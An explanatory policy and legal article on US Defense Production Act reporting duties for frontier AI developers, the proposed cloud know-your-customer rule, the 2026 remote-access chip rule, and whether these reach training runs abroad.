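# Defense Production Act reporting by US frontier AI developers and its reach to training runs abroad

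## What were the US reporting duties for AI developers, and how do they differ from cloud customer checks?

US reporting duties for AI developers go back to *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from the companies building the largest AI models on what they were training and how they protected it. Holders of very large groups of computers also had to report. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct, fund and survey industry for the national defense. Biden also told the department to propose a rule requiring cloud companies, which rent out computers, to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

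Both schemes used the amount of computing that goes into a model to decide what had to be reported, but they put the duty on different companies. A developer had to report on itself, while a cloud company would have reported only on its foreign customers. This difference largely determines whether the US government would have learned about a US company training its models in another country.

### Training runs, clusters and clouds

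A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts gradually as it processes text, images or other data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls and industry surveys, defined a training run in the Federal Register (2024) as any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power. The definition covers the long first stage, called pre-training, and later fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model, for example using human ratings.

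The size of a training run is the number of computational operations in it, where an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. The 2023 order counted both integer operations, which use whole numbers, and floating-point operations, which can use fractions. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Their example is the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI in the early 2020s. It can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, so one chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The 2023 order set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand A100s running nonstop at full speed would need just over a year to reach it.

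No single chip can do this in a useful time, so developers network thousands of them into a computing cluster that can train one model. The 2023 order counted a cluster as large if its machines were in a single data center, were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, which is the speed of about 320,000 A100s. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at full speed, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real training takes longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

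A developer can own its cluster or rent one. US law calls the rental business infrastructure as a service. The 2023 order took the term from the Trump administration's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which dealt with foreign hackers who used rented American servers. The customer runs its own software on the provider's machines, and the provider maintains the hardware. The customer may rent part of a shared machine or have whole machines to itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best-known providers.

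The 2021 order also directed the Commerce Department to propose that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign account holders, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules against money laundering. The 2023 order added AI training. The department then covered both identity checks and AI training in one proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), commonly known as the cloud know-your-customer rule.

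### Why governments use computing power as a trigger

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how governments previously learned of a new leading model when its developer announced it publicly or chose to tell them beforehand. To give officials earlier notice, a reporting duty must rely on something that is visible sooner than a model's capabilities, which become clear only after the model has been built and tested.

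A developer can estimate how much computing a training run will use before it begins, since it has to reserve the chips and pay for them. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing any trade secrets. More computing also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small firms. Most importantly, the amount of computing is related to capability. Researchers have found regular relations, called scaling laws, between the computing used to train a model and the errors it makes, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, for harmful purposes as well as useful ones. The European Union's AI Act uses the same kind of trigger, with a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

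Training compute remains a crude measure, and Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute each year, so dangerous models can fall below a fixed threshold. At the same time, more models exceed it as budgets grow. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

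A newer difficulty is that a model can gain ability after training by spending more computing on each answer, for instance by making many attempts at a problem (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). By this account, a developer might match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations using one trained with only 10^24. Ansari still regards training thresholds as a useful pre-screen, which seems about right for a mere duty to report. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer only has to do some paperwork. The serious error is missing a capable model below the threshold, because its developer doesn't have to tell the government about it.

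### The three instructions in section 4.2

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order gave the Secretary of Commerce three instructions, each with an interim threshold that would apply until the Secretary replaced it.

| Part of the order | Who reports | What triggers a report |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2(a)(i) | Companies that develop, or show an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models | More than 10^26 operations in training, or more than 10^23 if the data are mainly biological sequences |
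| 4.2(a)(ii) | Any company, individual or organization that acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster | One data center, links above 100 gigabits per second, a capacity of 10^20 operations per second |
| 4.2(c) | US cloud providers, about foreign customers | A training run of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size in the row above |

The developer's report was by far the most detailed of the three. Companies had to keep the government informed about any training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from sabotage and theft. They had to say who owned and held the model's weights, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and any measures they had taken in response.

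The Biden administration's order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that learns from broad data, generally without human labeling, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to show, or be easy to modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the economy or to public health. Examples in the order were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. A model could meet the definition even if safeguards kept ordinary users from reaching these abilities. A company could hardly apply this test to a model it had not yet trained, and in practice the duty to report depended on the number of operations used in training.

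Holders of clusters had to report only that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. This applied even if they trained nothing on it and only rented it to others or used it to run finished models. This was the only one of the three instructions that expressly required a location.

Under section 4.2(c), the cloud provider would have reported at least the foreign customer's identity and the existence of the training run. It would have known little about the model itself. The stated purpose was also narrower. Biden based the instruction on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks and the accompanying emergency economic powers, and it targeted models that could assist in such attacks. Foreign resellers, who rent capacity from a US provider and rent it out to others, would have had to pass the same information to the provider.

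The reporting duties for developers could also take effect sooner. Biden ordered the Secretary to require reports from developers and cluster holders within 90 days, but only to propose regulations for cloud providers in the same period. Proposed regulations aren't binding until the agency has considered public comments and issued a final rule. BIS was therefore able to send developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, in the same week that it first put the cloud rule out for comment.

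### Place, provider or person

Any rule of this sort needs a link between the training run and the country's law. A place-based rule covers what happens on the country's territory, so a data center in Texas falls under it no matter who owns or uses the machines. A provider-based rule puts the duty on a company because of the service it sells, and the government gets information about the customers through that company. A person-based rule applies to people or companies because of their citizenship or place of incorporation, wherever they act.

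Legal texts mix the three. The Trump administration's 2021 order counted a cloud service as American if a US person owned it or if it operated on US territory, which combines a test of person with a test of place. "United States person" covered citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and entities organized under US law, including their foreign branches. A branch is part of the company itself, whereas a foreign subsidiary is a separate company under foreign law, even if the American parent owns all of it. BIS later used almost the same definition for the "covered U.S. persons" who would report under its proposal in the Federal Register. The 2023 order placed the developer's duty on "companies", without specifying their nationality or where they trained.

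Suppose a company incorporated in Delaware trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in a data center in Norway. A person-based rule would require the company to report the run because it is a US company. A rule tied to US territory would not cover the run, because none of the machines are in the United States. A rule tied to cloud providers would not cover it either. If the developer owns the machines, there is no provider, and if it rents them from a Norwegian firm, the provider is outside the rule. Even a US provider would have had nothing to report, because its customer is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would not have required providers even to verify a US customer's identity, unless a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold capacity to a foreign person.

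The result is reversed for a Norwegian developer that works from Oslo and rents a US provider's cluster in Texas. Rules based on place and rules based on the provider both cover the training run, but a rule for US persons does not cover the developer. The person-based rule is also weaker because the government hears only from the company whose conduct is at issue, whereas a cloud provider can give a separate account.

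The main dates from the 2023 order to the present are these:

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs the 2023 order.
- 26 January 2024: BIS issues a mandatory survey to AI developers.
- 29 January 2024: BIS publishes the proposed cloud know-your-customer rule.
- 11 September 2024: BIS proposes quarterly reports on large training runs and clusters.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds the 2023 order.
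- 9 October 2026: Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report a new federal reporting requirement for AI companies, this time for security incidents.

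## What would the cloud customer rule have shown the government, and whom would it have missed?

The cloud know-your-customer rule would have given the Commerce Department the name, address and payment details of any foreign customer who trained a very large model with a US cloud provider, along with the size and dates of the training run. It would have missed nearly all training by US developers, wherever they did it. BIS took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024 and had not issued a final version when President Trump rescinded the 2023 order.

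### Which providers, and which customers

The duty would have applied to any US person that offers cloud infrastructure, including US companies that resell another provider's capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted about 25 direct providers and thought four large ones dominated the market. Its upper estimate of 1,837 companies included every telecommunications reseller in the country, but it expected that most of these resellers did not sell cloud services.

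The company offering the machines mattered more than their location. The rule would have applied to a data center in Norway if a US company ran it directly, but not if the company's Norwegian subsidiary was the provider, because BIS proposed to leave out foreign subsidiaries. Companies commenting on an earlier notice had asked for this exclusion, arguing that the Trump administration's 2021 order dealt with threats from US cloud products and that including subsidiaries would go beyond it. The gap could have been large, since cloud companies often serve foreign markets through local subsidiaries. A subsidiary that only resold its parent's capacity might still have come under the rules for resellers, but one with its own data center probably would not have.

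Each provider would have needed a written program for identifying customers. Before opening an account, it would have had to use "reasonable due diligence", rather than take the customer's word, to find out whether the customer and its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner was any individual who had substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would not have applied to the account.

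The provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's legal name, address, contact and payment details, where the customer would use the service, and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would also have had to verify the customer's identity, through documents or other means, keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify its customer identification program to BIS every year. A provider with a good enough program against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from reporting AI training.

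### From a rental contract to a report

A provider would have had to report any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The duty would have begun when the provider knew of the transaction. BIS borrowed its definition of knowledge from export control law, which counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a provider could not have escaped the duty by ignoring the evidence. BIS planned to set the technical conditions for a large model in separate interpretive rules, which it could update as the technology changed.

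The Bureau of Industry and Security gave four examples of when the duty to report would arise. In the simplest, a foreign company signs a contract to train a large model on a US provider's machines. In another, a US company invests in a foreign developer, pays partly in credits for its own computing services, and has reason to believe that the developer will use them to train such a model. In the third, the duty arises midway through a training run that did not meet the technical conditions at first but later turned out to meet them. In the last, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on machines housed in someone else's building. The company doing the training has to report, not the owner of the building.

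The provider had 15 days to file. Besides identifying the customer, the report had to include:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- its expected start and end dates
- the type of AI chip used
- how the customer protected the model's weights
- any security incident in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorized access to weights or source code

BIS did not ask for the cluster's location or any safety test results in this first report, though it could follow up with questions about national security risks.

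Providers could have worked out some of this from their own records. If a customer rented 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 100 days, the chips could perform at most about 5.4 × 10^25 operations, so the provider would know from the hardware alone that the customer couldn't reach 10^26. With newer chips about three times as fast, the same rental could pass the threshold, and the provider would have to find out whether the customer was training one model, training several smaller ones or running a finished product. A customer with whole machines to itself can keep its software private, so much of the answer would have to come from the customer. BIS seems to have expected this difficulty. It wanted providers to describe the tools they used to detect large training runs, and it asked for comments on which warning signs should create a presumption that a customer was training a large model.

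### Resellers and penalties

BIS would have made US providers responsible for their foreign resellers, so that the rule also covered foreign developers who rent through a reseller. Each reseller would have had to identify its foreign customers and report large training runs to the provider within 15 days. The provider would have had to send the report to BIS within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller did not comply and did not fix the problem, the provider would have had to stop supplying it. BIS could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers keep that information confidential.

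The penalties came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. The maximum civil penalty per violation was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. A provider that failed to report a $100 million contract for a large training run could therefore face a penalty of $200 million. Willful violations were crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

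### Why the rule did not cover US developers

The rule would not have covered US developers, whether they rented machines from a US or foreign company or owned them. Resellers, too, would have had to report only their foreign customers. Many of the largest training runs involve no cloud company, because developers such as Google and Meta train models in their own data centers.

These limits follow from the purpose of the 2021 order. The Trump administration was concerned that foreign hackers moved between rented servers before investigators could get records through the courts. The emergency powers law also requires a threat that comes at least largely from abroad, which makes it a poor basis for collecting reports on US companies that train models for themselves. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to collect those reports instead.

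A few training runs by US developers would still have appeared in the reports. A foreign subsidiary counts as a foreign person, so if a US developer rented computing power from a US provider through a Norwegian subsidiary, the provider would have had to report the run. The developer could usually have avoided this by having the US parent sign the contract and use the machines itself. The last BIS example also suggests that a US company training a large model for a foreign client would have had to report its own work.

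### The case for using cloud companies, and the objections

In the same month that President Biden signed the 2023 order, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government ensure that companies supplying computing power know who their customers are, keep records and report high-risk customers. It argued that this would allow more precise control over the development and spread of the most capable models, while imposing little on other developers. If four companies supply most of the capacity, officials can also learn about many developers from a few sources, which have their own billing and usage records.

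Egan and Heim wrote that the government would need a threshold it could change over time, clear instructions for providers, and enough in-house expertise to design and enforce the scheme. It would also need to get other countries to adopt similar rules. The BIS proposal did fairly well on the threshold and the instructions. It was weaker on other countries, because it reached foreign resellers only through their contracts with US providers and did not cover independent foreign clouds.

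When the Commerce Department first asked for comments on the identity checks in 2021, industry raised several objections, and most commenters worried about the cost. In reply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let providers fit their checks to their size and risks, and estimated a total cost of about $271,000 to $172 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because BIS did not know how many resellers the rule would affect. More than four fifths of the higher figure is for carrying out and updating the identity checks. Reporting on AI training would have cost much less, at about 20 minutes per report by the BIS estimate. That looks optimistic for a form that includes four years of security incidents. The estimate for identity checks is also doubtful, because it assumes that each provider opens between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that need checking, and the largest cloud companies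 surely open many more. BIS could not put a dollar figure on the benefits.

Privacy was another concern, particularly under European and Californian data protection law. BIS replied, with little argument, that the law either did not protect the information or allowed its collection under an exception. Its one real concession was to drop national identification numbers, which the 2021 order had listed among the records to keep, because it considered that requirement unduly burdensome. Providers also had to restrict the records to employees who needed them.

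Some commenters objected to a separate power in the 2021 order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or ban accounts from a country or person linked to cyberattacks. They expected it to drive US providers' foreign customers to competitors abroad. BIS answered that the Secretary would first have to consider the harm to US providers, and that a restriction would lapse after a year unless renewed. That answer doesn't fully address the concern, because a foreign developer might also leave just to avoid the reports. US providers would then lose the business and the government would lose sight of the developer, which is a good reason for the international coordination that Egan and Heim recommend.

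Other critics doubted that the checks would work. Some commenters in 2021 thought that skilled hackers would get around them. In 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, supported the goal but argued that flaws in the proposal would make it ineffective (ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024)). The doubt about evasion is more convincing for hacking than for AI training, because a hacker can rent a small server under a false name for a few days, whereas a training run of 10^26 operations is very expensive and occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. A foreign developer could still try to hide behind a US company, and the provider would have to find out who owned or controlled that company.

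### What became of the proposal

When President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025, he removed the instruction behind the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. The rescission did not affect the identity checks, which rest on a 2021 order Trump signed at the end of his first term, so BIS could in principle still finish that part of the proposal. The training reports would be harder to revive because the 2021 order does not mention AI. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether BIS still plans to complete any of the proposal.

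### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS has since taken a different approach to foreign data centers. On 19 November 2026, it put into effect an interim final rule, which is binding while the agency still takes comments. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The aim is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing limits on chip shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

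Those limits had largely not covered remote use. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that a seller would have needed a license to ship to it in China.

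Under the new rule, anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to supply such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits per operation, an A100 scores 4,992, so the threshold equals about 2,400 A100s. That is less than one percent of the cluster threshold in the 2023 order, and that many A100s would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. Data centers that share work over a network count together. Data centers already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license to continue.

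The rule depends on who uses the data center. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever they are incorporated, so a Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Data centers and chip exporters have to investigate who owns their customers, which makes this a kind of know-your-customer rule that also reaches foreign cloud companies. But a US developer with a US parent can train a model of any size in the same data center without counting toward the threshold.

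Under another part of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips going to companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports. These reports may show BIS that a US developer is receiving chips in Malaysia, but they cover the shipment, and the exporter may know nothing about what the developer trains with the chips.

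## What power does the Defense Production Act give to demand reports from AI developers?

The Biden administration relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to learn what US developers were training. This section lets the President demand information from "any person" in order to administer the Act or to study American industry. That power covers reports on AI models fairly well if the purpose is to find out what the defense industry could get from the models. Critics argued that the real purpose was safety regulation, for which Congress had not given the President this power. No court ruled on the question.

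### Orders, money and information

The better-known parts of the DPA concern production. Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles survive (Levin 2025, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*). The other four, which lapsed after the war, let the President requisition property, set wages and prices, settle labor disputes and control credit.

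Title I lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other business. In April 2020, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services used it for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. Title III lets the government expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies. The President normally must first determine that an item is essential to the national defense and that industry won't provide it in time without help.

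Section 705 is in Title VII, which contains the Act's definitions and various smaller powers. The section lets the government demand information, but not make a company build, sell, change or withhold a product. The President does not have to declare an emergency or find a shortage before using it.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705, published in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, applies to "any person." That term includes companies, partnerships, associations and state governments, and BIS takes it to include universities and charities too. A developer can fall under the section without selling anything to the military.

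The President may, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The words "or otherwise" allow a questionnaire, so BIS did not need a new regulation before it surveyed AI developers in January 2024.

The government can demand information only to enforce or administer the Act, but the President has discretion over what is "necessary or appropriate" for that. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether the US industrial base can support the national defense. The industrial base consists of the companies that directly or indirectly supply defense programs. The Commerce Department had already been running such studies since the mid-1980s.

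Before the government asks for information, an official has to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government has to make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. The second condition was easy to meet for AI, because officials had mostly learned about new models from the developers themselves.

A company's answers are confidential if the President considers them so or the company asks for confidentiality. Officials may then publish them only after a finding that secrecy would harm the national defense. A company that willfully refuses to answer, or an official who willfully breaks the confidentiality rule, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also subpoena the information and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. If the court orders the company to comply, further refusal is contempt of court.

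The fine is trivial for a company that spends many millions of dollars on one training run. Under the proposed cloud rule, by comparison, a provider could have faced a penalty of twice the value of the transaction. Congress last raised the section 705 fine in 1992, from $1,000. In April 2026 the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would raise it to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Even that would be a small cost for a large developer, whose executives probably care more about the threat of prison or a contempt order.

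### From the President to BIS

Congress gave these powers to the President, and presidents have delegated most of them. In *Executive Order 13603* (2012), President Barack Obama told the Secretary of Commerce to analyze whether the industrial base can support the national defense, and to recommend ways to make particular industries more competitive internationally. He also gave agency heads the Title VII powers they needed for their tasks under the order, and let them delegate those powers. The Secretary delegated the survey work to BIS.

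If a developer had refused to answer, its lawyers could have argued that the Commerce Department never received the power to issue subpoenas for industry studies. The passage on subpoenas in the 2012 order lists the powers over priorities and funding, an annual report on side deals in arms exports, and some work by the Treasury, but not industry studies. The list follows the word "include", so it may not be complete, and BIS regulations are written as if the agency can issue subpoenas in a survey.

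### How an ordinary survey works

BIS set out its survey procedure in the Federal Register (2015), in a rule that created part 702 of its regulations. A survey usually begins when another agency, such as the Defense Department or NASA, asks BIS to study an industry. The two agencies choose companies likely to have relevant information. These can include raw material suppliers several transactions away from the finished product.

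BIS staff then check that the survey has a defined purpose within the DPA and doesn't duplicate data they can already get. The White House budget office reviews the questions under a separate law on government paperwork. Finally, BIS sends the questionnaire with a letter explaining its purpose and the deadline. Typical questions concern employees, research, suppliers, customers and finances. On its survey page, BIS assures recipients that their answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding.

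A company can't use a promise of secrecy to a customer as a reason to refuse. It can ask for more time, though BIS generally gives no more than two weeks. BIS may exempt a company that has no connection with the industry, has no physical presence in the United States, or has been in business for less than a year. The last exemption, which BIS is free to refuse, makes more sense for small manufacturers than for AI, where a new company with rich investors can rent a large cluster within months.

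### The argument BIS made for AI

In September 2024, BIS explained in the Federal Register why it thought the DPA covered reports on large AI models. BIS first pointed to companies that already used AI in defense products. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers used AI to make their equipment more maneuverable and accurate. Makers of satellites and radar used it to pick out signals from noise, and cybersecurity firms used it to respond to attacks faster.

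BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve these products further. Other countries were trying to put such models into their defense systems, so American defense companies would need the models to stay competitive. The DPA links US industry's competitiveness to its ability to support the national defense.

BIS concluded from this that the government had to be ready to ensure that defense companies could get the models. The government therefore needed to know how many US companies were building them, planned to build them or had enough hardware to do so. Officials could then decide whether to encourage more development or support particular kinds of model.

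Defense companies also need reliable, secure models. An unreliable model could cause an accident that injures or kills someone, and an enemy might disable or manipulate a poorly protected one. BIS wanted to know how developers trained, tested and secured their models so the government could judge which ones were fit for defense work.

Finally, BIS argued that foreign adversaries, terrorists or other groups might use a model to develop weapons, so it also wanted to know about any dangerous abilities that developers had found. This included the results of red-team tests of whether a model could help people obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. These results would help officials decide whether the defense industry needed investment to counter the dangers, and whether developers had adequate safeguards against theft and misuse.

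The last part of this argument is the weakest. Industrial surveys routinely count producers and their equipment, and a military buyer has obvious reason to ask about reliability and security. But a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is little evidence of what US industry can supply. BIS had to add that the defense industry might need to respond to the danger. That is plausible, since the government might want more vaccines or better cyber defenses, but similar reasoning would let it ask about almost any dangerous product.

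### Objections about emergencies and wartime

Republicans in Congress began to object within weeks of the 2023 order. At a House hearing that December, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers called President Biden's use of the Act inconsistent and concerning, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). She pointed out that Biden was using emergency powers for AI but had not used them to speed up environmental permits for chip production.

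The following month Senator Mike Rounds said of AI, "There's not a national emergency", as quoted in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). Industry advocates also opposed the requirement, while the administration defended it, arguing that AI threatened national security. In June 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had meant the DPA for wartime supplies. She replied with other examples of its use, such as semiconductors, and did not directly defend the AI reports. This account comes from *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a critic of the reports.

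Section 705 doesn't require an emergency, though Rounds may have been right that there wasn't one. Under current law, even Title I doesn't require one. The Congressional Research Service lists a declared emergency or disaster among the conditions that the 2026 House bill would add. Obernolte's point fairly describes the Act as passed in 1950, but Congress has since repeatedly extended it beyond war.

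### How far "national defense" stretches

Almost everything in the DPA depends on its definition of national defense, which covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". It also covers preparing for disasters and protecting critical infrastructure. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

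In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains of an "ever-expanding definition" that administrations of both parties have used to subsidize favored industries. This is a good reason for Congress to narrow the Act, but a weaker argument that Biden broke the law, because Congress wrote much of the expansion into the Act itself.

When BIS quoted the Act's definition of national defense in 2024, it left out the sentence on critical infrastructure, which might have helped with the weakest part of its case. The Act defines critical infrastructure as physical or "cyber-based" systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health or safety. The 2023 order describes the dangers of dual-use foundation models in nearly the same words. A test showing that a model can find and exploit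 software flaws is plainly relevant to protecting power grids and telephone networks.

### Was it really safety regulation?

State officials saw the reports as a first step toward federal control. Twenty states signed a letter to Raimondo led by Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes, who said the administration could not "simply bypass congressional authority". Fox News reported that the signatories also feared federal control could lead to censorship of AI responses in the name of fighting disinformation. Reports alone would not have let officials change a model's answers, since the government would have needed another law to order changes. But officials who know what a company is building can also pressure it informally.

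The most detailed legal criticism comes from Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Mehra accepts that section 705 is a plausible source for the reporting duty and that its language gives the President broad discretion. But the information must help to administer the DPA, which she reads as a law for ensuring that the country has the goods and services it needs for defense. Presidents had mostly used it for tangible things such as minerals, vaccines and protective equipment. She argues that AI was not in short supply, since by her figures the market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the 2023 order.

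Mehra also argues that the order's stated aims, such as reducing bias, labeling AI content and protecting workers, have no clear connection to national defense. This is true of many parts of the order, but the reports themselves mostly concerned training, security and dangerous abilities. Still, the 2024 proposal's definition of red-teaming gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws testers look for. A developer might reasonably have wondered why BIS needed to know about discriminatory outputs to assess the industrial base.

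Her point about supply is weaker. A government can hardly know whether a product is scarce, or soon will be, without asking the producers, and Congress authorized studies of industrial capability without requiring a shortage. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries. Her disagreement with Biden is therefore largely about the reasons he gave, and BIS's 2024 proposal gave reasons closer to the ones she wanted.

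Fewer commentators defended applying the Act to AI. Before the dispute began, *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had described the Act as a potentially important tool for governing AI in national security. A Lawfare article, also published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), says, "The DPA already applies to AI." It discusses Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use the Act, probably under Title I, against the AI developer Anthropic. The article argues that Biden's precedent makes it harder for a company to deny that the DPA covers AI at all, but does not make every demand lawful. It calls a move from collecting information to Title I compulsion an "enormous escalation".

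This is a limited defense of the 2023 order, because an unchallenged precedent shows only that one administration read the law that way. It does include the strongest reason to accept the reports, that answering questions is a much lighter burden than supplying a product on the government's terms. The opposing concern is that a modest use of the Act makes a larger one easier. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called on Congress to consider targeted reforms before renewing powers that presidents had begun to use in new ways.

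### Regular reports and test results

In its 2015 rule, BIS described its surveys as "one-time exercises". In 2024 it proposed quarterly reports under a new section of the same regulations, saying that advances in AI required an "ongoing assessment". This was a change in practice, but probably a lawful one. Section 705 mentions reports and record-keeping without limiting how often the government may ask for them, and the 2012 order directs agencies to assess the industrial base "on an ongoing basis". The phrase "one-time exercises" comes from a passage on how many small businesses the 2015 rule would affect, and isn't part of the regulation itself.

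At a House hearing in March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace objected that the new powers had "no logical sunset", according to The Washington Times (2024). The 2023 order set no end date for the reports, but the power behind them, section 705, expires two years after the rest of the Act unless Congress renews it. Mace also worried about giving proprietary data to a department that had suffered a serious email hack the year before. The confidentiality rules can deter officials from leaking a developer's test results, but they won't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them.

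BIS's most unusual request was for test results. A traditional survey mainly covers a company's business, while a red-team report may describe exactly how to make a model do harm. Section 705 covers "books, records, and other writings", which is broad enough to include a written test report, but the power to collect records does not include the power to require tests. BIS asked for the results of testing that a company had conducted, so a developer that had done none would have had little to send. That supports the administration's claim that it was gathering information. It also made the reports less useful for safety, since careful developers would have had more problems to disclose than careless ones.

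### How a court might have decided

*The AI Executive Order*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster soon after President Biden signed the 2023 order, notes that a president can bind private companies only with power from the Constitution or Congress. It leaves open whether the DPA gave Biden enough power. The Supreme Court had already rejected one expansive claim of presidential power from the same period as the Act when it ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War.

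The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* would have made the administration's task harder, because it ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now have to decide for themselves what the law means, so BIS could not have relied on its own reading of "national defense" or "industrial base". But judges still have to respect discretion that Congress has clearly granted, and section 705 expressly leaves what is "necessary or appropriate" to the President. A court would probably have examined whether the reports served the purposes of the Act, and then allowed the administration some freedom in choosing the questions.

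Mehra expects courts to look for a clear connection, or "nexus", between a president's order and the purposes of the law that authorizes it. She takes this test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Bill Clinton issued under a procurement law. She adds that the government would have to point to specific threats and tangible defense needs. BIS showed the connection to defense reasonably well but was weaker on specific threats, since it mostly described what adversaries might do with future models.

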